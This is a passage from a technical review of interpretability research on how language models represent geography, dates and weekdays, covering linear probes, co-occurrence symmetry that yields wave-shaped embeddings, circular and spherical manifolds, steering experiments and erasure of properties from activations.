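The cities that the probe places in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they seem that the model has their locations wrong. Suppose an activation doesn't settle whether "London" means the city in England, at longitude 0, or the one in Ontario, at −81. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error lies between them, and if the two are equally likely, it is −40.5, in the middle of the ocean. A point in the Atlantic may therefore reflect uncertainty about which place a name refers to, or the probe's own errors.

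The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, suggested a better test, in which researchers ask the language model how far a city that the probe misplaces is from one that the probe places correctly. If the answer doesn't match the misplaced position, Davis argues, the model isn't using the map. He was willing to bet at very long odds that it wouldn't match. But a mismatch could also mean that the probe had misread a map that the model does use, so the test would be more convincing if researchers changed the city's position in the model's activations and checked whether the answer changed too.

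In a comment under jacob_drori's post about the globe, the writer gwern noted that people have long dismissed claims about language models on the ground that word2vec learns much of the same information and is "obviously" not a world model. One could instead argue that if recovering a map from a model's vectors is evidence of a world model, then word2vec has a rudimentary one. Barenholtz's numbers are compatible with both positions, because they measure how much geography each set of vectors contains, and the two sides disagree about how much geography, and in what form, amounts to a world model.

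## Why text statistics make coordinates linearly readable

Word2Vec learns only from which words appear near each other, yet a probe on its vectors recovers more than half of the variance in latitude and longitude. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. If two months, years or places co-occur at a rate that depends only on the distance between them, word embeddings will encode position as a set of waves, and a linear probe can recover the position by taking a weighted sum of those waves.

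### From counts to vectors

The argument starts with a table that has one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j occur near each other. For two unrelated words, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The entry for the pair is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

This quantity is 0 for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, 0.67 for words that co-occur twice that often, and −2 for words that never co-occur. Except for extreme values, it is close to the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), a standard measure of association, which is 0.69 for words that co-occur twice as often as chance predicts.

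An embedding has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so it can't store the whole table. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec's training approximately finds the vectors whose inner products best reproduce the table. Those vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplying by the table only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The embedding keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its number in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

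So the position of a word like "April" depends on the shape of the leading patterns. In general a computer has to find these patterns numerically, but symmetry can determine them in advance.

### Why the patterns are waves

The symmetry assumption is that January and February co-occur as often, relative to chance, as June and July or any other two neighbouring months. In symbols, M_ij = C(distance between i and j) for some function C, called the kernel. The distance wraps around for months, so December is one step from January.

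The four seasons are the smallest useful example. Suppose the table has 1 for each season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Multiplying it by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) for spring, summer, autumn and winter gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8 for spring, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for summer, −0.8 for autumn and 0 for winter. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Using the two patterns as coordinates puts the seasons at the corners of a square, in the right order.

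Two patterns remain. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same value for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of only 0.2, so it slightly raises spring and autumn and slightly lowers summer and winter, which bends the square into a saddle. Different numbers in the table would change the eigenvalues but not the patterns, as long as the entries still depended only on distance.

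The same calculation works for a cycle of any length. Spread the words evenly over positions x from −1 to 1, where the two ends meet, and take the pattern cos(πnx), which completes n cycles. Multiplying it by the table gives, for the word at x,

Σ C(s) cos(πn(x + s)) = [Σ C(s) cos(πns)] · cos(πnx)

where the sum runs over all steps s to other words. Expanding the cosine on the left also produces sine terms, but they cancel because C is the same for a step forwards and a step backwards. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The sine wave with the same n has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. Apart from a common scale, the vector for the word at x is

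(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

and each squared amplitude a_n² is proportional to the eigenvalue for that wave. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, slow waves have the largest amplitudes and become the first principal components.

### The months as a circle

Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential kernel fits both months and years well. For months, C(s) is the sum of e^(−distance/σ) over all the ways around the year, because a mention of April near January could refer to this year's January or the next. The width σ controls how quickly association fades. With many evenly spaced words, the squared amplitudes are

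a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

Half a year is a distance of 1, so σ = 0.5 means that the basic exponential falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every three months. The kernel is then about 0.76 for neighbouring months, 0.43 for months a quarter of a year apart and 0.28 for opposite months. The first three pairs of waves are:

| Cycles per year | Squared amplitude | Amplitude | Share of the variance |
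|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.54 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.30 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.21 | 8% |

(The formula for exactly 12 points gives slightly larger squared amplitudes: 0.298, 0.102 and 0.054.)

The first pair puts the months 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.54 and accounts for over half of the variance, so a plot of the first two principal components shows a circle. In the second pair, the months go around a smaller circle twice a year. Adding one of this pair's two waves as a third dimension bends the big circle into a saddle, as in the example with the seasons. Researchers had already noticed this shape in language models and named it after Pringles crisps.

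### Rebuilding a position from waves

A linear probe for the time of year has to turn these waves back into x. The classical formula for doing this is a Fourier series:

x = (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The variance of x, spread evenly from −1 to 1, is 1/3. The nth sine wave has a variance of 2/(π²n²), so it accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the total. The first sine wave recovers 61% of the variance, the first two recover 76%, the first three 83% and the first ten 94%. The cosine waves get no weight because they have the same value at x and −x.

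If x is the date, running from −1 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, the probe with only the first wave predicts 0.64 sin πx. For the start of October (x = 0.5), it predicts 0.64, which is about three and a half weeks too late. For 12 December (x = 0.9), it predicts 0.20, which is early August, and for New Year's Eve it predicts the middle of the year. The errors are largest around the New Year because x jumps from 1 to −1 at midnight, while the waves continue smoothly. Adding more waves confines the error to a shorter period.

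The waves have different amplitudes in the embedding, so the probe must divide each coefficient in the series by its wave's amplitude. With σ = 0.5, the first three weights are in the ratio 1.19:1.05:1.02, ignoring signs. Each extra wave needs about as large a weight as the last but explains less, so ridge regression shrinks the contribution of the fast waves most.

A property can therefore be linearly decodable even though the model does not store it along a straight line. The months in this example lie on a closed curve, and a probe must combine many waves to get a value that increases steadily from January to December. Yet three sine waves are enough for an R² of 0.83. A high R² for latitude or year of death likewise doesn't show that places or people lie in order along a line. The probe's weights define a direction, but the activations may vary smoothly with position along a curve.

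### Years and places, which don't wrap around

A sequence of historical years has a first and a last year, so shifting them all by one step no longer leaves the table unchanged. For this case, Karkada and colleagues solved the eigenvector problem for the exponential kernel. The patterns are still sines and cosines, but they no longer come in pairs of equal amplitude, and they don't complete a whole number of cycles. Plotting the first two against each other gives an open horseshoe instead of a circle.

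The ends of the sequence no longer meet, which makes the coordinate much easier to read with a linear probe. With σ = 0.5 again, the first wave completes only 73% of a period over the sequence. It falls slightly near the start, rises through most of the range and dips near the end. This wave alone accounts for about 92% of the variance of an evenly spread coordinate, compared with 61% for the first wave when the sequence is a cycle.

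Even so, the curve bends back. If the sequence ran from 1700 to 2020, the first wave would have the same value in 2020 as in about 1920, and a probe could distinguish the two years only by also using the next wave. The first wave rises with the date from about 1750 to 1920, so a probe fitted only to those years and relying mainly on this wave would place 2020 about a century too early. This may partly explain why Barenholtz's probes on Llama 2 did badly outside the range of their training data, although they could use many more patterns.

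Karkada and colleagues also worked out how the error depends on the number of principal components. For evenly spaced points on a cycle, a probe using r components leaves at most about 12/(π²(r − 1)) of the variance unexplained. For two coordinates on a square grid that wraps around in both directions, the error falls only as 1/√r, because the components include waves running in many directions and only those along the two axes help the probe. With 100 components, the unexplained variance is at most about 1% for the single coordinate and 12% for the pair. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's observation that a few components put places roughly in order, while accurate distances took many more.

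One test used word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, with probes fitted to 60 randomly chosen years and tested on the rest. The training error fell at the predicted rate as the number of components grew. The test error also fell at first, but without a penalty it rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, the number of training years, because the probe could then fit any labels. Adding a ridge penalty removed this peak.

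### Checking the symmetry in real text

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They counted two words as co-occurring if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. In the resulting table, the entries for pairs of months depended mostly on the interval between the months and closely followed the exponential kernel, except for each month's entry with itself. This discrepancy is harmless if it is the same for every month, because it then raises all eigenvalues equally and does not change the patterns.

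Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Replacing the entry for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart reproduced the individual entries with an R² of 0.87. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 on the second, where the theory predicts 30 and 60. The months' positions in the first four components matched the predicted ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

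The embeddings for years from 1700 to 2020 also follow the predicted curves, except for kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years have unusual co-occurrence rates, which breaks the symmetry slightly.

The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their overall scale. For simplicity, it assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, although the real table has about as many negative as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues also computed their embeddings directly from the table instead of training word2vec. The good fit is therefore evidence that text has the symmetry, but the claim that trained word vectors would show the same waves rests on their earlier work.

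They then compared the predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "In the year 1776" and recorded the activation at the last token. The months again formed a circle and the years an open curve. The years also showed a pattern unrelated to time: 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations because Gemma processes each digit as a separate token.

### The map of 48 states

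The theory is harder to apply to places because they are not evenly spaced, so no formula gives the patterns. Karkada and colleagues built an artificial table for the 48 contiguous American states, in which the entry for two states was 10 · e^(−d/20), where d is roughly the distance between their centres in degrees. They computed the table's eigenvectors numerically. The leading ones vary slowly across the map, like the waves for months and years, but less regularly.

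Similar maps appeared in the leading components of real vectors from three sources: Wikipedia word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B, and EmbeddingGemma, which turns whole texts into vectors. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers skipped the first component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others. They chose the numbers 10 and 20 and judged the resemblance by eye, so this test is looser than the one for months.

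Similar maps have misled researchers before. In the 1970s, geneticists applied principal component analysis to human genes across continents, found gradients and waves, and read them as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that such waves arise whenever similarity fades with distance, whether or not there was a migration. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes a related problem in neuroscience called "phantom oscillations", where principal component analysis can produce waves from smooth data that contain no oscillation, with the slowest waves explaining the most variance.

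Karkada and colleagues rely on this same mathematics, so it doesn't weaken their derivation, but it limits what the maps from Gemma can prove. Slow waves across the states show that nearby states have similar activations. A model that learned geography in another way, such as from statements of which states border each other, would probably produce such waves too. To show that the waves come from co-occurrence, a researcher would have to change the text statistics and see whether the vectors change too.

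### Removing the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues did something close to this with word embeddings. They changed the table so that every pair of months appeared to co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, which set all the entries between months to zero. If the circle came only from months appearing near each other, it should have disappeared. But embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order, and the inner products between the months' vectors came close to the co-occurrence values that the researchers had removed. (They left May out when finding the circle, because "may" is also a common verb.)

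The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Even if "December" and "January" never appeared together, both would occur often with "ski" and rarely with "beach", so they would get similar vectors. An embedding with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words could also reproduce these zero counts. One with 1,000 dimensions can only keep patterns that many words share, and those patterns imply the missing values.

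Karkada and colleagues turned this into a model. Suppose each seasonal word i has a peak time t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero, falls off on both sides and averages zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over t gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) · [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. The symmetry that the first argument assumed now follows from a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words at once. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Blanking out the months changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so with enough seasonal words the leading patterns hardly move.

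To test this explanation, the researchers built small tables containing only the months and a few helper words, still with zeros between the months. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, didn't put the months in order. When the helpers were drawn from the 100 most seasonal words, quadrupling their number roughly halved the error. Adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly. It is unsurprising that the seasonal words worked well, since they were picked by how strongly their vectors related to those of the months. The success of random words is more informative, because it suggests that weak seasonal signals are spread widely through the vocabulary.

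The same reasoning should apply to places. A town that text never mentions alongside its neighbours could still get a vector similar to theirs if it shares rivers, foods, surnames or football leagues with them. It is therefore hard to rule out the co-occurrence explanation by showing that two places rarely appear together. However, the experiment altered a table of counts, and nobody retrained a language model on text without those sentences, so it is an extrapolation to say that the model's circle would survive their removal.

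### Where the symmetry breaks down

The symmetry is a strong assumption, and it holds only for some words in some texts. Storan and colleagues looked for it among stars and constellations, where co-occurrence should depend on how far apart two objects are in the sky. In general Wikipedia text, the correlation between co-occurrence and closeness in the sky was 0.01, because words like "Orion" and "Aries" mostly had other meanings there. In four stargazing guides with less than a hundredth as much text, it was between 0.22 and 0.45. (They had selected these guides from 24 astronomy books because they showed the correlation.)

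Countries probably break the symmetry on a world map, because two French cities are likely to co-occur more often than a French and a German city the same distance apart. This problem doesn't arise for the American states, which all belong to one country. On a world map, the patterns might first separate continents and countries and only then show position within them, which would fit Barenholtz's finding that probes mostly sort places by country. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the argument to concepts nested inside broader ones, and reports a good match with the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. A combined theory for places would need to account for both distance and this nesting.

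The theory also gives little indication of how accurate a probe should be on real names. Its vocabulary of 25,000 common words includes the months, years and states, but few of the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset.

### From word embeddings to language models

The proofs cover only word embeddings. Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, take a step towards language models by analysing next-token prediction. Their example is a set of prompts that give a project's starting day and ask when it will finish. They prove that if changing Monday to Tuesday moves all the probabilities one day later, then the best last-layer activations have inner products that depend only on the interval between days. This is the same symmetry as in the table of months, and it again makes the eigenvectors waves. But the proof assumes that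 training can set the last layer's activations freely, within a limit on their size, so it doesn't cover how the earlier layers compute them, or the middle layers that researchers usually probe.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested how far co-occurrence can replace what happens between layers. They tried to predict the average activation over each of the 1,000 most common tokens, layer by layer, using the model's own weights but a fixed substitute for attention. These are the average cosines between predicted and true activations, after subtracting the overall mean:

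| Substitute for attention | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Each token processed without context | 0.797 | 0.686 |
| Co-occurrence rates | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| The model's own average attention between tokens | 0.907 | 0.830 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much, but not all, of the effect of average attention. Using it improves on processing each token without context by only about 0.04, about a third of what the model's own average attention adds. (With Qwen3 14B, co-occurrence did far worse than no context, but a numerical instability made that result unreliable.) The test doesn't measure how much co-occurrence shaped the model's weights, and the most common tokens include few names of places or people.

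Averages also leave out what a model does with a particular sentence, which matters more as training proceeds. Adler and colleagues replaced attention in three Pythia models with an average version that ignores word order. This made no difference to how well the models predicted text for about the first hundred training steps, but it made their predictions increasingly worse later in training.

The word "May" shows how context affects a single vector. In Wikipedia embeddings, one vector represents both the month and the verb, so it lies off the circle. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the name of each month, May stayed out of place in every layer. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its place between April and June over successive layers. A fixed table of co-occurrences can't explain this movement, which Karkada and colleagues leave as an open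 problem.

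## Lines, circles and spheres: the shape of these representations

A linear probe reduces each activation to one number, so it can't show how the activations vary in other directions. Suppose a model placed the years of a century evenly along a straight line. A probe could predict the year with an R² of 1. If the model bent the line into a half-circle, R² would still be 0.986. If it wound the line into a coil like a spring, R² would be 1 again, because height along the spring would increase steadily with the year.

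Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes barely improved on their linear ones. The activations could still lie on a curve like the coil, where the two kinds of probe would also perform equally well.

A model may benefit from representing a value such as the year along a curve instead of a straight line. If it stores only a coordinate z, running from 0 in 1900 to 1 in 2000, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with the year. If it also stores z², the sum z − z² peaks in 1950 and can pick out the middle of the century. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest that representations curve through many dimensions because this lets later layers compute more functions of the value with weighted sums.

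### Distances along a curve

Modell and colleagues define a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as years and the number of years separating them. They assume the model gives each value its own vector of length 1 and that a small change in the value makes a small change in the vector. The vectors then form a manifold, a smooth curve or surface on which the values lie in order. A timeline becomes a curve and a yearly cycle becomes a loop, though either may bend and stretch.

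A further assumption limits the stretching. For nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two vectors depends only on the distance d between the values, and is roughly 1 − c·d², where c is a constant. Two vectors of length 1 with similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so these two are about √(2c)·d apart. Adding up many small steps gives the main theorem, that distance along the manifold is √(2c) times distance in the concept. If c were 0.02 for years, each year would cover a length of 0.2 along the curve and each decade a length of 2, however much the curve bent.

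Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, after isolating the part related to years with a sparse autoencoder. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were too far apart for the distances to fit. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the distances fit with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

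This supports the theorem less strongly than the 0.99 suggests. Every curve matches some way of measuring distance, and the researchers adopted the logarithmic scale after the plain one failed. The evidence would be more convincing if the same formula worked for models released in other years.

Their other two examples use OpenAI's embeddings of short texts instead of a language model's activations. For dates, distance along the loop correlated at 0.97 with distance around the calendar. For colours arranged by hue, they call the match only "weakly plausible".

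### Scoring one shape against another

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a general way to compare shapes. The researcher proposes a shape by writing a formula for the distance between any two labels. For example, with dates on a scale from 0 to 1, a line puts 1 January and 31 December almost 1 apart. A circle of radius 1 puts them next to each other, and puts 1 January and early July on opposite sides, at a distance of 2.

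Classical multidimensional scaling then finds points that have these distances, and ridge regression fits a projection W from the activations to the points. The result is a linear probe whose targets are positions on the proposed shape. On held-out items, the researcher compares the distances between projected activations with the distances d_ij that the shape requires:

S = Σ (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

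Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means the squared errors add up to about a tenth of the squared distances.

They gave models with 2 to 70 billion parameters short texts about three people, such as the dates on which each took a bus, followed by an unfinished sentence like "The first person that took a bus was". These are scores for Llama 3.2 3B, with the best shape's score on shuffled labels for comparison:

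| Property | Line | Logarithmic line | Half-circle | Circle | Best shape, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the year | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | 2.27 | 1.00 |
| Duration | 1.87 | 2.94 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 0.51 |
| Date of a 20th-century event | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.99 | 1.71 | 0.72 |
| Time of day | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 0.99 |

Durations clearly fit a logarithmic line best, with a day about as far from a week as a week is from a month. Tiblias and colleagues caution that this may be because the durations in their texts were spaced logarithmically. For time of day, the circle at the end of the prompt scored little better than it did with shuffled labels, but it was clear at the token for the time itself.

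The shape also depended on the question. When prompts with the same dates ended by asking who did something in a particular season, the activations at the end of the prompt formed one cluster per season instead of a circle. A claim about shape therefore applies to one token position and one kind of prompt.

The scores for different shapes aren't fully comparable. Distances between points on a circle vary less than distances between points on a line, so they are easier to match by accident. Across three models, shuffled labels scored about 0.8 to 1.0 for dates on a circle but only about 0.5 for durations on a logarithmic line. The circle's lead of 0.4 over the line for dates is therefore weak evidence by itself that the models represent dates as a circle, although the circles that other researchers have found for months make this plausible. Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times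 to establish which shape scored best, but that can't correct for this difference between shapes.

### A globe for cities and a sphere for stars

For cities, Tiblias and colleagues used texts about where three people live and asked which of two lives closer to the third. They compared a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere with distances measured straight through the Earth, and distances over the Earth's surface. The choice matters most across the Pacific. San Francisco and Tokyo are 262 degrees of longitude apart on a flat map but 98 on a globe.

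The sphere scored highest in all three models, from 2.14 to 2.29. Surface distances scored 1.98 to 2.12, and the flat map and cylinder scored 1.77 to 2.07. But a sphere is easier to match by chance. Normally distributed random points, scaled to fit as well as possible, would score about 1.4 for an evenly covered sphere and 0.9 for a flat map twice as wide as it is high. The same calculation gives 1.0 for a circle and 0.55 for a line, close to the scores measured with shuffled labels. All the scores for cities are well above these chance levels, so the activations do contain geographic information. But the preference for a sphere is tentative, because it beats the flat map by only about 0.2 and the published controls with shuffled labels don't include cities.

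An ordinary linear probe for latitude and longitude can't show whether a model represents places on a flat map or a globe, because it would do well on either. If places were evenly spread between 60° south and 60° north on a perfect globe, a weighted sum of the three spatial coordinates would predict latitude with an R² of 0.997. Longitude is harder to predict because it runs in a loop, but R² would still be 0.90 for places evenly spaced along the equator from 125° west to 150° east, a range that leaves out most of the Pacific.

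A globe-shaped representation would also help explain why Barenholtz's probes failed so badly on the Americas. If the model represented longitudes on a perfect circle, a probe fitted only to places between 15° west and 150° east would put Dallas at about 49° east, an error of 146 degrees. That is close to the median error of 153 degrees with Llama 2 7B.

*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) found another sphere in how models represent the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. The researchers gave seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is". They then predicted each object's position from the first eight principal components of the models' activations, using a linear regression fitted to all the other objects. In six of the seven models, R² reached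 0.65 to 0.85 at the best layer, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses.

When the regression predicts the position of Betelgeuse, its training data still include Rigel and the constellation Orion, so it could do well using only information about which constellation the star is in. A constellation's typical radius is 10 to 15 degrees, not much less than the median error. But eight components can't hold a separate direction for each of 88 constellations, so the constellations must be roughly in the right arrangement.

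Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tested whether the sphere might be a flat star chart, by estimating how much each coordinate of the sphere and the chart contributed to the distances between activations. The coordinate unique to the chart, which jumps where the chart's left and right edges should meet, contributed nothing. This evidence for a sphere is more direct than the evidence for cities. But the sphere depends on the prompt, and it nearly vanished from the first eight components when the sentences weren't about what is close to what.

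### Seven weekdays or a ring

Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but researchers disagree about whether the space between the days means anything. A smooth curve can always be drawn through a few points, so the curve doesn't show that the space between them is meaningful.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is two days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth loop through the seven averages. They fitted a second loop to the model's probabilities for the seven days. Distances along the two loops correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months.

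They then steered the model, changing an activation step by step while watching the output. When they moved the activation along the loop, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line through the middle, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbors. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the curved geometry shapes the model's behavior.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, argue that smooth steering at layer 28 shows little, because the model turns activations that close to the output almost directly into probabilities. They instead steered the same model at layer 2, at the weekday's token in sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved around the loop in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between.

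They also measured how strongly a tiny change to the layer-2 activation affects layer 28. For changes along the loop, the effect was 3.7 times as large between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves. For changes in all directions together, it was only 1.12 times as large, and in GPT-2 XL there was almost no difference. Earlier work suggests that models are least sensitive around the activations they normally produce, which would mean that activations between weekdays are not normal ones. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that an activation is normal.

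They also tested whether anything might fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle. Time of day was the natural candidate, since Monday evening is closer to Tuesday than Monday morning is. In sentences giving a time and a day, the time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as much. Steering the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction off the circle, which separates "early" from "late", shifted the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not in the gaps between weekdays.

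With sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", making the two days more equally likely moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps on the circle either. At an even split, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, and some fell between the positions of different days. Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each text with each of the other six and found that most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius and left seven separate clusters.

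Together, these tests are good evidence for seven separate states arranged in a circle. The time-of-day test is the most convincing because it compares the circle with a direction that does control the predicted hour. The sensitivity test is less convincing because the pattern was weak in one of the three models and came partly from changes in the scores of the weekday names themselves.

### Years and places have more values

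The result may not apply to years or places. No day comes between Monday and Tuesday, so training gives a model little reason to use the space between their representations. But nine years come between 1950 and 1960, and many towns lie between Paris and Marseille. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe did almost as well on a century missing from its training data, which suggests that the missing years lie between their neighbours. Separate states this close together would also be hard to distinguish from a continuous curve.

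*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) examined Gurnee and Tegmark's data on artworks and American places in Llama 2 7B. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's method instead searches for the smooth functions of the year that a weighted sum of the activation can predict best. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the year itself, but others were also predictable. Combinations of the first five roughly picked out single decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44. For places, many of the functions picked out individual states. The model therefore has both a gradual scale and something like membership in decades and states.

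Modell also steered along the curve for years, and the model's answers about release dates moved towards the target year. This worked best at layers 8 and 14 of 32, so Gupta and colleagues' objection to steering near the output doesn't apply. But Modell counted any answer within two years of the target as a success, so a representation that changes in small steps, rather than smoothly, would also pass. Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts, such as colour, for future work. Running their sensitivity test on places might reveal steps at state or national borders, even if positions within each state vary smoothly.

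### What "approximately linear" can mean

A property with two values, such as singular and plural, is little use for studying shape, because two points always lie on a line. When Tiblias and colleagues asked only whether a month was warm or cold, nearly every shape fitted equally well. For grammatical number and grammaticality, "linear" means that one direction separates the two classes across many different nouns or kinds of error.

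The structural probe measures each word along many directions, so for sentence structure, "linear" refers to a flat subspace of the activations. The words can be arranged in almost any way within that subspace.

Coordinates and dates can be linear in a looser sense, since a weighted sum of an activation's components gives roughly the right value even if the activations lie on a curve or a sphere. The activations for cities may lie on a sphere within a three-dimensional subspace. Those for years lie on a curve, while the probe's direction is a straight line across it. Adding enough of that direction to the activation for 1900 would raise the probe's estimate to 1990, but the result could be unlike any activation the model produces for a year.

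## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe for the year computes a weighted sum that the model itself may never compute, so only an intervention can show whether the model uses what the probe reads. It is hard to intervene on one property without changing others.

### Tense in a network that has no use for it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used natural language inference, a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, about 70,000 for training, so that tense could not help a network choose an answer. They trained small networks, of types older than the transformer, on these pairs and others on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for the tense of new sentences.

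The probes did about equally well after either kind of training. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and in one type of network the probes reached 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary pairs. Probes for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from GloVe, which supplied the starting values for the networks' word vectors. With random starting values, accuracy in the same type of network fell to about 63%, but again it was almost the same whether or not the training pairs varied in tense. The researchers also trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, after inserting a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though the letter was irrelevant to the task.

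Activations tend to keep whatever distinguishes one input from another, useful or not, as probes on untrained networks also showed. Language models are a different case, because tense, number and even latitude at least occasionally help them predict text. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that language models ignore these properties, but it does mean that high probe accuracy can't be evidence that they use them.

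### Erasing a property

If a model relies on a property, erasing it from the activations should make the output worse. To erase one direction, researchers set every item's reading along it to the average:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

where d is a vector of length 1 along the direction and μ is the mean activation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), for example, uses this formula on a direction that marks which language a model is writing in. If the mean is (1,1) and d is (1,0), an activation of (5,2) becomes (1,2). Everything at right angles to d stays the same.

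One direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore fitted a probe, erased its directions, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. They applied it to BERT's activations just before the step that predicts words, and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main test BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any erasing. Apart from the number of directions, the figures are percentages correct:

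| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Words right after erasing | Words right after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
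| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

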